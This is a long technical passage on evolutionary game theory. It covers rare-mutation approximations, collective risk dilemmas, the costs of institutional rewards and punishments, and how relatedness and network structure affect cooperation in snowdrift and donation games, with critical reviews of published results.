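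A common shortcut assumes that mutation is so rare that each new mutant either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, prove that as μ approaches zero, the population spends almost all its time in uniform states. With two types that mutate equally often, the share of time at full cooperation is

ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D).

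McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, gives another proof and extends the result to a wider class of processes. The result is useful because it replaces a calculation over Z + 1 states with two fixation probabilities. It simplifies the calculation much more when there are many strategies.

The result is sensitive to differences in mutation rates between strategies, even when all the rates are small. In a three-strategy example with ten players, Fudenberg and Imhof make players of one strategy mutate a hundred times less often than the others. This raises the share of time the population spends at that strategy from 6 to 87 per cent. If cooperators mutate less often than defectors, the formula above therefore understates cooperation.

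A theorem about the limit does not give a bound on μ, but *How small are small mutation rates?* (Wu, Gokhale and colleagues, 2011) gives one for two-player games. If the game has no stable mixture, μ only needs to be small compared with 1/(Z ln Z). If it has one, μ must be below a threshold that shrinks like e^(−Z)/√Z. The requirement depends on the waiting time in the previous table, because a mixture must end before the next mutation for the population to be uniform most of the time.

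For the two examples used here, the highest mutation rates at which the population is uniform 99 per cent of the time, with β = 1, are:

| Population size | Donation game | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 700 million |
| 100 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 260 trillion |

The exponent in Wu and colleagues' formula should be read as proportional to Z, with a factor that depends on the payoffs and β. In this snowdrift game the exponent is about Z/4, so a literal e^(−Z) would be much too strict. They also note that the difference between the games disappears when Zβ is about 1, for example at β = 0.02 in a population of 50. Selection is then too weak to protect the mixture.

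Above these limits the shortcut can be badly wrong. For the snowdrift game with b = 3, c = 2 and β = 1, it predicts full cooperation 12 per cent of the time and full defection 88 per cent, but a population of 100 that mutates at any plausible rate stays close to its mixture, with just under half cooperating. If c is 1, the sum of the gaps is 72.5 and the shortcut predicts full cooperation almost all the time, while the true share of cooperators is about 80 per cent. In both cases it correctly predicts which type is more common, as the result of Antal and colleagues guarantees, but it gets the amount of cooperation wrong.

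Genetic mutation may be rare enough in a small population for the rare-mutation assumption to hold, but Antal and colleagues expect mutation to be frequent when it represents human experimentation. The assumption is fairly harmless in a donation game, but researchers also use it for games with stable mixtures. Duong and colleagues, for instance, adopt it for both hawk-dove and collective risk games when they calculate the cost of incentives.

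### Long-run cooperation under collective risk

Santos and Pacheco did not use the shortcut. They calculated how often a population of 50 has each possible number of cooperators, with β = 5 and a mutation rate of 1 in 100. Groups have six members and need three contributors, and a contribution costs a tenth of the endowment. They found that at high risk the population spends most of its time with cooperators in the majority, wherever it starts. With the endowment set to 1, their equations give the following, next to what the shortcut would predict:

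| Risk r | Average share of cooperators | Time with a majority cooperating | Shortcut: time at full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 74% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 72% | 99.9% | 100% |

At a risk of 0.5, the gaps sum to −1.23, so the shortcut predicts almost permanent defection, although most people cooperate most of the time. The shortcut therefore gets the more common type wrong. The guarantee for two-player games does not apply, because its proof requires the gap to be linear in j.

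The middle row also shows how chance can carry a population past the starting barrier. Cooperators earn less than defectors when there are 11 or fewer of them, and an infinite population below the barrier would stay near full defection. But the disadvantage is never more than a tenth of the endowment. Even at β = 5, when copying changes the number of cooperators, it increases it at least 38 per cent of the time, and mutation keeps adding new cooperators. A population of defectors takes about 8,300 steps on average (about 166 per person) to reach 30 cooperators, which is near the stable mixture. After that, it has 11 or fewer cooperators only about a tenth of the time.

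Santos and Pacheco call this tunnelling and conclude that it makes the barrier irrelevant. That is reasonable for 50 people, but the conclusion depends heavily on population size. Without mutation, the odds of rising rather than falling, multiplied over all the steps up to the barrier, come to about 3.5 per cent for 50 people. A population of 500 has ten times as many steps, and the product is less than one in a trillion. Mutation at a rate of 1 in 100 helps, but a large population still needs some other way to get over the barrier.

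Santos and Pacheco varied the group size from 4 to 48 in a population of 50, at a cost-to-risk ratio of 0.1, and found that large groups cooperated less here too. The difference was smaller when half the group had to contribute than when two contributors were always enough. Large groups do worse partly because, as in infinite populations, their members are seldom pivotal.

The other part comes from the fixed population. In groups of 48, the probability that two people are in different groups is only 2/49, or about 4 per cent. Contributing can then raise a cooperator's payoff relative to a defector's by at most 4 per cent of rB, which is less than the cost at this ratio. Defectors therefore earn more at every level of cooperation, whatever the threshold. In a very large population, groups of 48 that need 24 contributors could still sustain some cooperation at the same ratio.

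In the extreme case where the group is the whole population, the gap equals the within-group difference, as in the linear public goods game. This difference is −cB for every j, so the collective risk game becomes a constant-gap game. If r exceeds c, rational players could still stay at an outcome with exactly M contributors, but players who copy whoever earns more would copy the defectors.

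## What it costs to reward cooperators or punish defectors

An institution such as a government can change the payoff gap directly. Raising every cooperator's payoff by θ or lowering every defector's payoff by θ changes the gap from g(x) to g(x) + θ at every x. People who copy higher earners respond only to differences in payoff, so both policies lead to the same share of cooperators. Their costs differ because the number of cooperators to pay can differ from the number of defectors to fine.

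### The same incentive in three games

In a large population playing the donation game with c = 1, an incentive of θ changes the gap to θ − 1. An incentive of 0.9 slows the decline of cooperation but doesn't prevent it, while an incentive of 1.1 makes everyone cooperate.

In the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2, the gap becomes 1 + θ − 2x, and the stable share of cooperators is (1 + θ)/2. Raising the incentive θ by 0.1 increases this share by five percentage points, until everyone cooperates at θ = 1.

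In the collective risk game, the incentive works like a cut in the cost of contributing. With groups of six, a threshold of three, a contribution cost of c = 0.1, a risk of r = 1 and B = 1, an incentive of θ = 0.05 halves that cost. The tipping point falls from 12 to 8 per cent cooperators, and the stable share rises from 74 to 80 per cent. Above θ = 0.1 everyone cooperates. A small incentive matters more when the risk is low. At r = 0.2, cooperation dies out from any starting share without an incentive, but with θ = 0.04 the population settles at 52 per cent cooperators if it starts above 29 per cent.

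When the institution stops providing incentives, cooperation collapses in the donation game, while in the snowdrift game cooperators fall back to half the population. In the collective risk game with r = 1, a population that has passed 12 per cent cooperators settles at 74 per cent without the incentive.

As more people cooperate, rewarding cooperators costs more and punishing defectors costs less. In the snowdrift game, three quarters of the population cooperate at θ = 0.5, so rewards cost 0.375 per head. Punishments cost 0.125 per head if the institution spends 1 to lower a payoff by 1. At θ = 1 everyone cooperates, so there is nobody to punish, but rewards cost 1 per head for as long as they continue.

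### The cheapest incentive when the gap is constant

Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, look for the incentive that minimises expected spending while keeping cooperation at or above a required level ω. They study the donation game and the linear public goods game under the Fermi rule. They assume that mutation is rare, so a single mutant appears and the institution pays until one of the two types has disappeared. When j of the Z individuals in the population cooperate, rewarding cooperators costs jθ per time step and punishing defectors costs (Z − j)θ, where θ is the amount spent on each individual rewarded or punished. The expected total cost is the sum of these costs over all values of j, each multiplied by the expected number of time steps the population spends with j cooperators.

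The required level of cooperation sets a minimum incentive. For a constant gap δ, the ratio of the two fixation probabilities is e^(β(Z−1)(δ+θ)), so cooperators make up at least a share ω in the long run if

θ ≥ θ_0 = ln(ω/(1 − ω))/((Z − 1)β) − δ.

A larger incentive can cost less in total than the smallest one that achieves a target level of cooperation. In one example, three people play a donation game with b = 1.8 and c = 1, which gives a gap of −1.9. At β = 10, 70 per cent cooperation requires an incentive of 1.94, and the expected total cost is 26.4. An incentive of 2.16 lowers the cost to 25.6 and raises cooperation to more than 99 per cent. An incentive close to 1.9 almost cancels the gap, so neither type has much of an advantage. The population then stays mixed for longer than it would with a larger incentive, and the institution keeps paying during that time.

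This saving is possible only when selection is strong enough. Duong and Han prove that below a critical β, the total cost always rises with θ, so θ_0 is the best choice. This critical value is 5.75 in this example and 3.04 for the same game in a population of 50.

They also prove that rewarding cooperators costs less than punishing defectors when θ is too small to cancel the payoff gap, and more when θ is larger, because small incentives leave few cooperators to reward and large ones leave few defectors to punish.

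However, their cost calculation leaves out what the institution spends while everyone cooperates or everyone defects. When mutation is rare, the population is almost always in one of these states. An institution that keeps rewarding a population of cooperators would therefore spend far more than the calculation suggests. The result applies to an institution that can suspend payments when the last defector disappears and resume them when a new one appears.

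Another way to save money is to reward cooperators only while they are scarce. Duong and colleagues (2024) study rewards that stop once there are more than t cooperators, again in games with a constant gap. Each reward then has to be larger. In a donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and ten players, if only a lone cooperator is rewarded, the payment must be 11 to make cooperation as common as defection in the long run. By the same calculation, the payment in the snowdrift game must be only 2, because the gaps there add up to −2 instead of −11.

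### The bill when the gap varies

Duong and Han invert a matrix to find how long the population spends with each number of cooperators. Apart from a factor for how often cooperators and defectors meet, each row has a 1 on the diagonal. The entry to its left is minus the probability that the next change in the number of cooperators is a fall, and the entry to its right is minus the probability that it is a rise. When the payoff gap is constant, these probabilities do not change from row to row, and a standard formula gives the inverse. That formula no longer applies when the gap varies, because the probabilities then differ between rows.

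In their 2025 paper, Duong and colleagues drop the assumption of a constant gap and call the inversion intractable. They prove what happens in limiting cases and compute the rest numerically. But this seems too pessimistic, because another assumption they change makes the problem easier. Duong and Han let the first mutant be a cooperator or a defector with equal probability. The 2025 paper instead lets mutants arise in each uniform population in proportion to the time spent there. Write h_0 = 1 and

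h_j = exp(β[(δ_1 + θ) + (δ_2 + θ) + ... + (δ_j + θ)]).

The expected number of time steps with j cooperators is then

Z²(h_(j−1) + h_j) / [j(Z − j)(1 + h_(Z−1))]

for any sequence of gaps. This works because the number of cooperators changes by one at a time, so in the long run rises from j to j + 1 are as frequent as falls from j + 1 to j.

The formula reproduces the limits that Duong and colleagues prove. With no selection, copying ignores payoffs, so rewards and punishments both cost Z²θ(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(Z − 1)) in every game, or 283θ for ten people. With very strong selection, and an incentive large enough to put cooperators ahead at every j, rewards cost Z²θ (100θ for ten people) and punishments cost Z²θ/(Z − 1) (11θ). Under Duong and Han's assumption about the first mutant, these strong-selection costs become 191θ and 147θ, so how much cheaper punishment is depends heavily on where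 mutants come from.

In the collective risk game, the strong-selection result requires the incentive θ to exceed the whole contribution cB, because a lone cooperator never saves her group when the threshold is above one. In the snowdrift game, the total cost has no finite limit under strong selection as long as the incentive leaves a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, because both the time before one type disappears and the total cost grow exponentially with the selection intensity β.

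The table below compares the snowdrift game with a stag hunt (R = 3, S = 0, T = 2, P = 1), using the formula with ten people and β = 1. Duong and colleagues simulate both games for ten people, but call the game with the snowdrift payoffs "hawk-dove".

| Incentive θ | Snowdrift: rewards | Snowdrift: punishments | Stag hunt: rewards | Stag hunt: punishments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 315 | 298 | 30 | 26 |
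| 0.5 | 499 | 290 | 77 | 21 |
| 1 | 421 | 117 | 133 | 18 |
| 2 | 351 | 52 | 222 | 26 |

Incentives cost more in the snowdrift game than in the stag hunt because selection keeps snowdrift populations mixed, while it quickly drives stag hunt populations to all cooperators or all defectors. As the reward gets larger, its total cost in the snowdrift game rises, falls as the reward removes the mixture, and eventually rises again. In the stag hunt, the total cost rises steadily.

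Duong and colleagues report the opposite, with the cost of rewards rising steadily in the hawk-dove game and peaking before a sharp fall in the stag hunt. Their descriptions of the punishment costs don't fit the formula either. All four descriptions fit if the two games are swapped, so they most likely mixed up the labels.

They simulate the collective risk game with 20 people in groups of five, a threshold of two, c = 0.1, B = 1 and risks from 0.01 to 0.9. When selection is strong, the institution's total cost rises with θ, then falls and rises again. This pattern is more pronounced at higher risk because selection preserves the mixture of cooperators and defectors much more strongly, so the institution pays for longer unless it offers enough to remove the mixture. At a risk of 0.3, cooperators earn more than defectors only when there are four to seven cooperators, and never by more than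 0.013. At a risk of 0.7, they earn more when there are two to eleven, by up to 0.16.

### Does the required incentive deliver?

When the gap varies, Duong and colleagues replace δ in the formula for θ_0 with the average of δ_1 to δ_(Z−1). This is correct under rare mutation, because the ratio of the fixation probabilities depends only on the sum of the gaps. But the average does not reflect the order of the gaps. The snowdrift game and the stag hunt in the table both have an average gap of −2/9, so the formula gives the same incentive for both, although the snowdrift game has a stable mixture and the stag hunt has a tipping point.

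In a snowdrift population of 100 with β = 1, the formula gives an incentive of 0.042 for 90 per cent cooperation. That incentive moves the mixture to only about 51 per cent cooperators, and the population stays near that mixture at any plausible mutation rate. Raising the share of cooperators in the mixture to 90 per cent takes an incentive of about 0.83, roughly twenty times as much.

In the stag hunt, the formula correctly predicts the long-run outcome, but the population may never reach it. With the same incentive of 0.042 and the same population size, a single cooperator among defectors has about a one in 300 billion chance of taking over. An institution that wants to see a change would do better to offer an incentive that removes the tipping point.

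The formula can also overestimate the incentive needed. In the collective risk game with 50 people, groups of six, a threshold of three, c = 0.1, r = 0.5 and β = 5, it gives an incentive of 0.025 for 50 per cent cooperation. But with a mutation rate of 1 in 100, this population averages 54 per cent cooperation without any incentive. The formula would give 0.025 for any other threshold too, because the threshold does not affect the average gap.

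### A fixed budget creates a varying gap

The incentives above are the same size however many people receive them. With a fixed budget, like the reward fund described earlier, each person receives less as more people share it. Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2012) study this in *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, using a public goods game where each contribution benefits only the other members of the group. Without incentives, the payoff gap is therefore −c at every x.

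The institution has a budget of I per group member, or NI per group. It either divides this equally among the group's cooperators or uses it to reduce the defectors' payoffs by equal amounts. Averaged over randomly formed groups, the payoff gap is

- with rewards: −c + I[1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² + ... + (1 − x)^(N−1)]
- with punishments: −c + I[1 + x + x² + ... + x^(N−1)]

With rewards the gap falls from NI − c to I − c as cooperators become more common, and with punishments it rises from I − c to NI − c. If I is between c/N and c, the gap changes sign. Rewards then produce a stable mixture, as in the snowdrift game, and punishments produce a tipping point, as in the stag hunt. For groups of five with c = 1:

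| Budget per member | Rewards: stable share of cooperators | Punishments: cooperation takes over above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | Never |
| 0.25 | 11% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 30% |
| 1.2 | 100% | Any mixed start |

The two columns add up to 100 per cent in the middle rows because the punishment formula is the reward formula with cooperators and defectors swapped. Punishment can maintain full cooperation with a budget just above c/N, a fifth of the budget required for rewards here, but it can't establish cooperation when few players cooperate at first.

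Sasaki and colleagues avoid this problem by letting people stay out of the game. If joining has a cost, people in a population of defectors do better by staying out. Once most have done so, cooperators can spread again in the few groups that form. If people occasionally try new strategies and the punishment budget exceeds c/N, the population reaches full cooperation from any starting point. The option to stay out does little to help rewards, which still need a budget of c per member for full cooperation. The result depends on people being free to refuse, so it fits joint ventures and clubs better than problems like flooding, which affect people whether or not they take part.

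### Fixed budgets under collective risk

In the collective risk game, the payoff gap varies even without incentives. Góis, Santos and colleagues (2019), in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, add a fixed budget to the version used by Santos and Pacheco. In their main example, 50 people play in groups of ten with a threshold of five, c = 0.1, r = 0.5, β = 5 and a mutation rate of 1 in 100. In a very large population with the same payoffs, a budget of 0.02 per group member has these effects:

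| Policy | Cooperation dies out below | Stable outcomes above that |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 56% cooperate |
| Rewards | Never | 63% cooperate |
| Punishments | 28% | 71% cooperate, or everyone if the start is above 81% |

A lone cooperator receives the group's whole reward budget of 0.2, twice the cost of contributing, so rewards remove the tipping point. Punishments lower the tipping point only slightly, because about 70 per cent of people are defectors at that point and each loses only about 0.03 on average. When defectors are rare, a few of them share the full penalty, so full cooperation also becomes stable.

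Góis and colleagues find corresponding differences in the finite population. It usually has an intermediate number of cooperators with rewards, but with punishments it alternates between high and low cooperation and spends more time at the low end. In further simulations with a budget of 0.025 and thresholds of three and seven, rewards help more groups succeed when the risk is low, and punishments do slightly better when it is high.

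The best policy they find uses rewards until half the population cooperates and punishments after that. In Sasaki and colleagues' formulas, the reward and punishment sums are equal at x = 0.5, and the reward sum is larger below that point and smaller above it. The threshold and the risk don't affect where to switch, because they change the payoff gap in the same way under either policy. If the institution can't tell exactly how many people cooperate, Góis and colleagues recommend switching late, because at low risk an early switch does much more harm than a late one.

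They see the importance of rewards as good news for climate policy, because international agreements rarely include a way to punish anyone. But their model assumes that somebody has already funded the budget. Paying into it is also a public goods problem, as they acknowledge, and the rewards would require funding indefinitely.

### Cooperation that is not worth its price

An incentive can produce cooperation and still leave people worse off if it costs more than the cooperation is worth. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, therefore look for the incentive that maximises total payoffs minus the institution's spending. They cover only the donation game and the linear public goods game, where the gap δ (a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's) is constant, and they write that their explicit formulas depend on this.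 They prove that if spending θ raises a cooperator's payoff by aθ, the best θ is either zero or close to −δ/a, the amount that exactly cancels the gap. When the best θ is not zero, it gets closer to −δ/a as selection gets stronger.

Part of this result comes from the welfare measure, which adds up welfare over the time the population spends mixed and leaves out the time it spends in full cooperation. A policy that keeps the population mixed for longer therefore scores higher. Suppose a = 1, so that rewards only transfer money. In a population of 100 under very strong selection, raising the incentive just above the cancelling level lowers this measure by about 40 per cent, even though it raises long-run cooperation from 50 to nearly 100 per cent and would raise average welfare over all time.

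Their comparison of rewards with punishments is more convincing. Punishment costs both the institution and the defector, while a reward benefits whoever receives it. By their measure of welfare, rewards do better than equally efficient punishments in a population of 100 at any efficiency above about 9 per cent. They found a punishment worth using only when the benefit of cooperation was exceptionally large compared with its cost, for example 25 times as large.

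In a large population that settles into a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, average welfare in the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2 is 1.5. Rewards of size θ, up to 1, that only transfer money raise it to 2 − (1 − θ)²/2. Punishments of the same size that cost the institution as much as they cost defectors raise it to 1.5 + θ²/2. Both reach 2 at θ = 1, but a small reward raises welfare much more than a small punishment. At θ = 0.1, the gains are 0.095 from rewards and 0.005 from punishments.

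If a fifth of the money spent on rewards is lost on the way, the best policy in this snowdrift game raises cooperators' payoffs by 0.7. At that level, 85 per cent of people cooperate and average welfare is 1.81. Persuading the remaining 15 per cent would cost more than their cooperation is worth. In a large donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and the same loss, the best policy is instead to raise cooperators' payoffs by just over 1, because any reward that raises them by less than 1 is wasted. Everyone then cooperates, and average welfare is about 0.75.

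## Spatial structure and relatedness

People and other organisms rarely meet partners at random, because offspring stay near their parents and neighbours deal mostly with neighbours. Taylor and Day (2004), in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, note that researchers trying to explain cooperation typically look for ways in which cooperators meet each other more often than by chance. These more frequent meetings help cooperators in both the donation game and the snowdrift game, but in the snowdrift game, living on a grid does not always produce them.

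### Hamilton's rule and the synergy term

Suppose that each player meets someone of her own type with probability α and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A cooperator's partner then cooperates with probability α + (1 − α)x, and a defector's partner with probability (1 − α)x. The difference is α at every x, so the payoff gap in the donation game is αb − c, and cooperation spreads if

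αb > c.

This is Hamilton's rule, which William Hamilton published in 1964. Biologists call α relatedness. It is one half for full siblings, so helping a sibling spreads if the benefit is more than twice the cost.

The rule is this short because help is worth b to cooperators and defectors alike. It is enough to know how many more cooperating partners cooperators have. When the gap varies, a cooperating partner is worth more to one type than to the other, and David Queller added a synergy term for such cases in 1985. Let D = R − S − T + P, the same coefficient that makes the gap vary in a well-mixed population. The gap becomes

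g(x) = α(T − P) + (S − P) + D[α + (1 − α)x].

The bracket is the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates. Since this chance depends on x, the sign of the gap can too. In the donation game, D is zero, so the condition reduces to Hamilton's rule.

In the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2, D is −2 and the payoff gap is 1 + α − 2(1 − α)x. The stable share of cooperators rises from 50 per cent without relatedness to 61 per cent at α = 0.1 and 75 per cent at α = 0.2. Everyone cooperates once α reaches one third, whereas cooperation in a donation game with the same b and c requires α above two thirds.

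Relatedness of this kind helps cooperators in every snowdrift game. The payoff gap can also be written as α(R − P) plus (1 − α) times the well-mixed gap. At the well-mixed equilibrium, the well-mixed gap is zero, so the payoff gap is α(R − P), which is positive.

### The rule for graphs

A network of neighbours can have a similar effect to relatedness. In 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues studied the donation game on networks where each player has k neighbours. At each step a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site, with higher payoffs giving a better chance of winning it. Under weak selection, this death-birth process favours cooperators in a large population if b/c > k.

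*The conflict between self-interaction and updating passivity in the evolution of cooperation* (Wang, Zhu and Szolnoki, 2023) derives the rule from random walks. A cooperator competes for an empty site with her neighbours' neighbours, who are two steps away. She bears a cost that such a competitor may not bear, but her neighbours are more likely to cooperate than the competitor's neighbours. In a large population, this difference in the likelihood of cooperating is 1/k as large as the difference between the cooperator and the competitor themselves. So cooperation is favoured if b/k > c, which is Hamilton's rule with relatedness 1/k.

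In a population of Z, the exact condition is

b/c > k(Z − 2)/(Z − 2k).

With 100 players who have four neighbours each, selection favours cooperation only if the benefit exceeds 4.26 times the cost. If each player is connected to at least half the population, no benefit is large enough.

The calculation uses only pairs of players because payoffs in the donation game are sums of the effects of separate acts. With a synergy term, a player's payoff also depends on whether she and her partner both cooperate. Comparing that payoff with a competitor's type involves three players, so the calculation needs more than the similarity between pairs.

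Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, reach the same condition, b > kc, with a shorter argument. A rare cooperator on a lattice has about one cooperating neighbour on average, so she gains b and loses kc. They write that simulations with four neighbours roughly confirm this, because cooperators persist only when c/(b − c) is below about 0.2. But that threshold means b must exceed about 6c, not 4c, so the agreement is looser than they suggest.

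The rule also depends heavily on who competes with whom. If a player reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour, weak selection never favours cooperators in the donation game, however large the benefit. Hauert and Miękisz explain that cooperators in this birth-death process help the players they compete with, while under death-birth updating, competitors tend not to play each other.

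### The snowdrift game on a lattice

In 2004, Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported that spatial structure often lowers cooperation in the snowdrift game. They measured the cost of cooperation by v = c/(2b − c), which rises from 0 when shovelling has no cost (c = 0) to 1 when its cost equals its benefit (c = b). The share of cooperators in a well-mixed population is 1 − v.

In their model, players on a lattice play all their neighbours, then copy those who earned more with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. In a well-mixed population, this rule gives the replicator equation. EvoLudo, Hauert's tutorial website, offers the model with three, four, six or eight neighbours and with players who update all at once or one at a time. It reports the same qualitative result for all of these versions.

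Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, give figures for eight neighbours:

| v | Cost c if b = 3 | Cooperators, well mixed | Cooperators on the lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Below 0.55 | 90 to 100% | Nearly everyone |
| 0.1 to 0.78 | 0.55 to 2.6 | 22 to 90% | Fewer, often by more than 10 percentage points |
| Above 0.78 | Above 2.6 | Up to 22% | None |

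The upper limit on v comes from a lone cooperator among defectors. With R scaled to 1 and P to 0, she earns 1 − v from each of her eight neighbours, and each of them earns 1 + v from her. She can survive if 8(1 − v) is at least 1 + v, so v can be at most 7/9, or about 0.78.

### Why cooperators form branches

With b = 3, c = 2 and eight neighbours, a cooperator earns 1 from each defecting neighbour and 2 from each cooperating one. If n of her neighbours cooperate, she earns 8 + n. A defector with m cooperating neighbours earns 3m.

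A defector with at most two cooperating neighbours earns at most 6, less than any cooperator. Cooperators therefore advance easily into regions full of defectors, and even a lone cooperator can start a new branch. But a defector with five or more cooperating neighbours earns at least 15, while a cooperator next to a defector earns at most 15. Defectors therefore survive in the gaps between branches and hollow out solid blocks of cooperators.

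In the donation game, by contrast, with b = 10 and c = 1, a cooperator with n cooperating neighbours earns 10n − 8 and a defector with m earns 10m, so the cooperator does better only if n > m. A lone cooperator earns −8, less than any defector. Cooperators survive in compact clusters, where those at the edge still have many cooperating neighbours.

The synergy term, D, accounts for the contrast. In the donation game, one more cooperating neighbour adds b to the payoff of either type. In this snowdrift game it adds 1 to a cooperator's payoff and 3 to a defector's, so D = −2. Cooperators therefore gain little from clustering, while a defector gains a lot from being surrounded by cooperators.

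In simulations of the donation game by Fu and colleagues, cooperators have at least three times as many cooperating neighbours as defecting ones, and near the extinction limit of c/b ≈ 0.15 they need clusters of about 60 to survive. In the snowdrift simulations, cooperators have more defecting than cooperating neighbours once v exceeds about 0.32.

Fu and colleagues call this negative assortment, but their measure compares cooperating neighbours with defecting neighbours rather than comparing either with the population average, so a random mixture with 40 per cent cooperators would also count as negatively assorted. The branches in their pictures are better evidence of negative assortment than the sign of the measure.

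They also suggest that biologists could use cluster shapes to tell which game microbes are playing. Compact patches would indicate a prisoner's dilemma, and thin branches a snowdrift game. This works only when the cost of cooperation is fairly high. At low v, snowdrift cooperators also grow as one large cluster, although the defectors inside it form specks instead of strips.

### A different rule for copying

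The 2004 result seemed to contradict earlier work by Timothy Killingback and Doebeli, who found in 1996 that a lattice raises cooperation in the hawk-dove game, which has the same ranking of payoffs as the snowdrift game. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) traces the disagreement to the rule for copying other players. Players in the 1996 study always copied the highest earner nearby, while those in the 2004 study copied better earners only with some probability.

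To test this, they simulated 10,000 players across the whole plane of two-player games. They used lattices with four, six and eight neighbours, random networks with the same numbers of neighbours, and several update rules. When the probability of copying was proportional to the payoff difference, lattices lowered cooperation in the snowdrift game, had almost no effect in most prisoner's dilemmas, and raised cooperation in the stag hunt. When players always copied the best earner, lattices with six or eight neighbours raised cooperation in all three games.

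Doebeli and Hauert's finding is less robust than they claim. It holds up well across lattices and several probabilistic rules, but it reverses when players copy the best earner. In a 2009 review, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez conclude that population structure has no general influence on evolutionary games.

Their results also weaken the usual contrast, in which spatial structure helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and hurts it in the snowdrift game. The best-known evidence that it helps in the prisoner's dilemma comes from Martin Nowak and Robert May, who in 1992 used a game with S and P practically equal. That game lies on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, and a lone cooperator loses almost nothing by cooperating.

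The number of neighbours matters partly because it affects how often a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. On a square lattice with four neighbours per player, they never are, and Roca and colleagues found little difference between this lattice and a random network. With six or eight neighbours, about 40 per cent of pairs of a player's neighbours are linked, and the lattice differs much more from a random network.

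Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, in *Networking Effects on Cooperation in Evolutionary Snowdrift Game*, placed 1,000 players on a ring and gradually replaced local links with random ones. When each player on the ring has four neighbours, everyone cooperates up to a v of about 0.25, where a well-mixed population would have 75 per cent cooperators. Over a wide range of higher costs, the ring has fewer cooperators than a well-mixed population. Random links shrink the range of costs at which everyone cooperates but raise cooperation over much of the remaining range. In these networks, the spread in the number of neighbours predicts the limits of these ranges better than the number of triangles does.

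### The right population to compare with

Hauert and Miękisz question the comparison itself, because players on a lattice have also played the neighbours they compare payoffs with. If well-mixed players do the same, and each also plays k − 1 random others, the stable share of cooperators falls from 1 − v to

1 − v(k + 1)/(k − 1).

With b = 3 and c = 2, the baseline share of cooperators falls from 50 per cent to 36 per cent with eight partners and 17 per cent with four. The lattice has more cooperators than this new baseline for every value of c, so Hauert and Miękisz conclude that spatial structure always favours cooperation in the snowdrift game.

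Their argument does well to separate two effects. Playing against one's competitors hurts cooperators, and clustering helps them. The formula also correctly predicts that cooperators die out at v = (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is 7/9 for eight neighbours. But a lattice produces both effects, so whether moving a well-mixed population onto one would raise cooperation depends on their sum. Under this copying rule, the sum is negative when the cost of cooperating is high.

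### Weak selection and the σ rule

Under weak selection, the effect of a network takes a simple form. Ohtsuki and Nowak showed that, on a large random network where everyone has k neighbours, the population behaves like a well-mixed one whose payoff gap is larger by a constant Δ. The network therefore works like a flat incentive, except that Δ can be negative. Its size depends on the update rule:

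- If players compare payoffs with a random neighbour, Δ = (R + S − T − P)/(k − 2).
- Under death-birth updating, Δ = [(k + 1)(R − P) + S − T]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)].

Roca and colleagues list these corrections but seem to have swapped the labels for death-birth updating and a related imitation rule. In the donation game, the formula they label "imitation" gives b > kc, which is the result for death-birth updating.

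For the snowdrift game with b = 3, the stable shares of cooperators are:

| Cost c | Well mixed | Comparing payoffs, 8 neighbours | Comparing payoffs, 4 neighbours | Death-birth, 8 neighbours | Death-birth, 4 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 72% | 83% | 82% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| 2.5 | 29% | 21% | 7% | 43% | 64% |

Death-birth updating raises cooperation at every value of the cost. Payoff comparison raises it when cooperators are in the majority and lowers it when they are in the minority. The pattern that Hauert and Doebeli found on lattices therefore appears even under weak selection and without a lattice. Strong selection on a lattice is worse for cooperators because the reduction in cooperation begins at a v of about 0.1 instead of 0.5.

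In 2009, Corina Tarnita and colleagues found a rule that covers many more population structures. Suppose that players occasionally switch type at random, equally often in both directions. Under weak selection, cooperators make up more than half of the population on average if

σR + S > T + σP.

σ depends on the population structure, the update rule and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. In a well-mixed population, σ = (Z − 2)/Z, and the condition is the same as requiring the payoff gaps to have a positive sum. In a large network where each individual has k neighbours and updating is death-birth, σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1).

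In the donation game the rule becomes b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1), and in the snowdrift game it becomes v < σ/2. A larger σ therefore helps cooperators in both:

| Structure | σ | Donation game: b/c must exceed | Snowdrift with b = 3: cooperators in the majority up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, well mixed | 1 | Impossible | c = 2 |
| 8 neighbours, death-birth | 1.29 | 8 | c = 2.35 |
| 4 neighbours, death-birth | 1.67 | 4 | c = 2.73 |
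| 3 neighbours, death-birth | 2 | 3 | c = 3 |

This does not conflict with the lattice result of 2004. On large regular networks where players compare payoffs with a neighbour, σ is 1, so the rule predicts no benefit from structure. The rule also concerns only whether cooperators outnumber defectors, while Hauert and Doebeli compared the share of cooperators with the share in a well-mixed population. At c = 2.5, payoff comparison on a network with four neighbours cuts that share from 29 to 7 per cent, but cooperators are a minority in both cases.

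The choice of update rule thus matters more for the snowdrift game than the choice between weak and strong selection. In simulations by Hauert and Miękisz on a lattice with four neighbours and weak selection, death-birth updating raised cooperation above 1 − v at every cost, while birth-death updating did so only at low costs.

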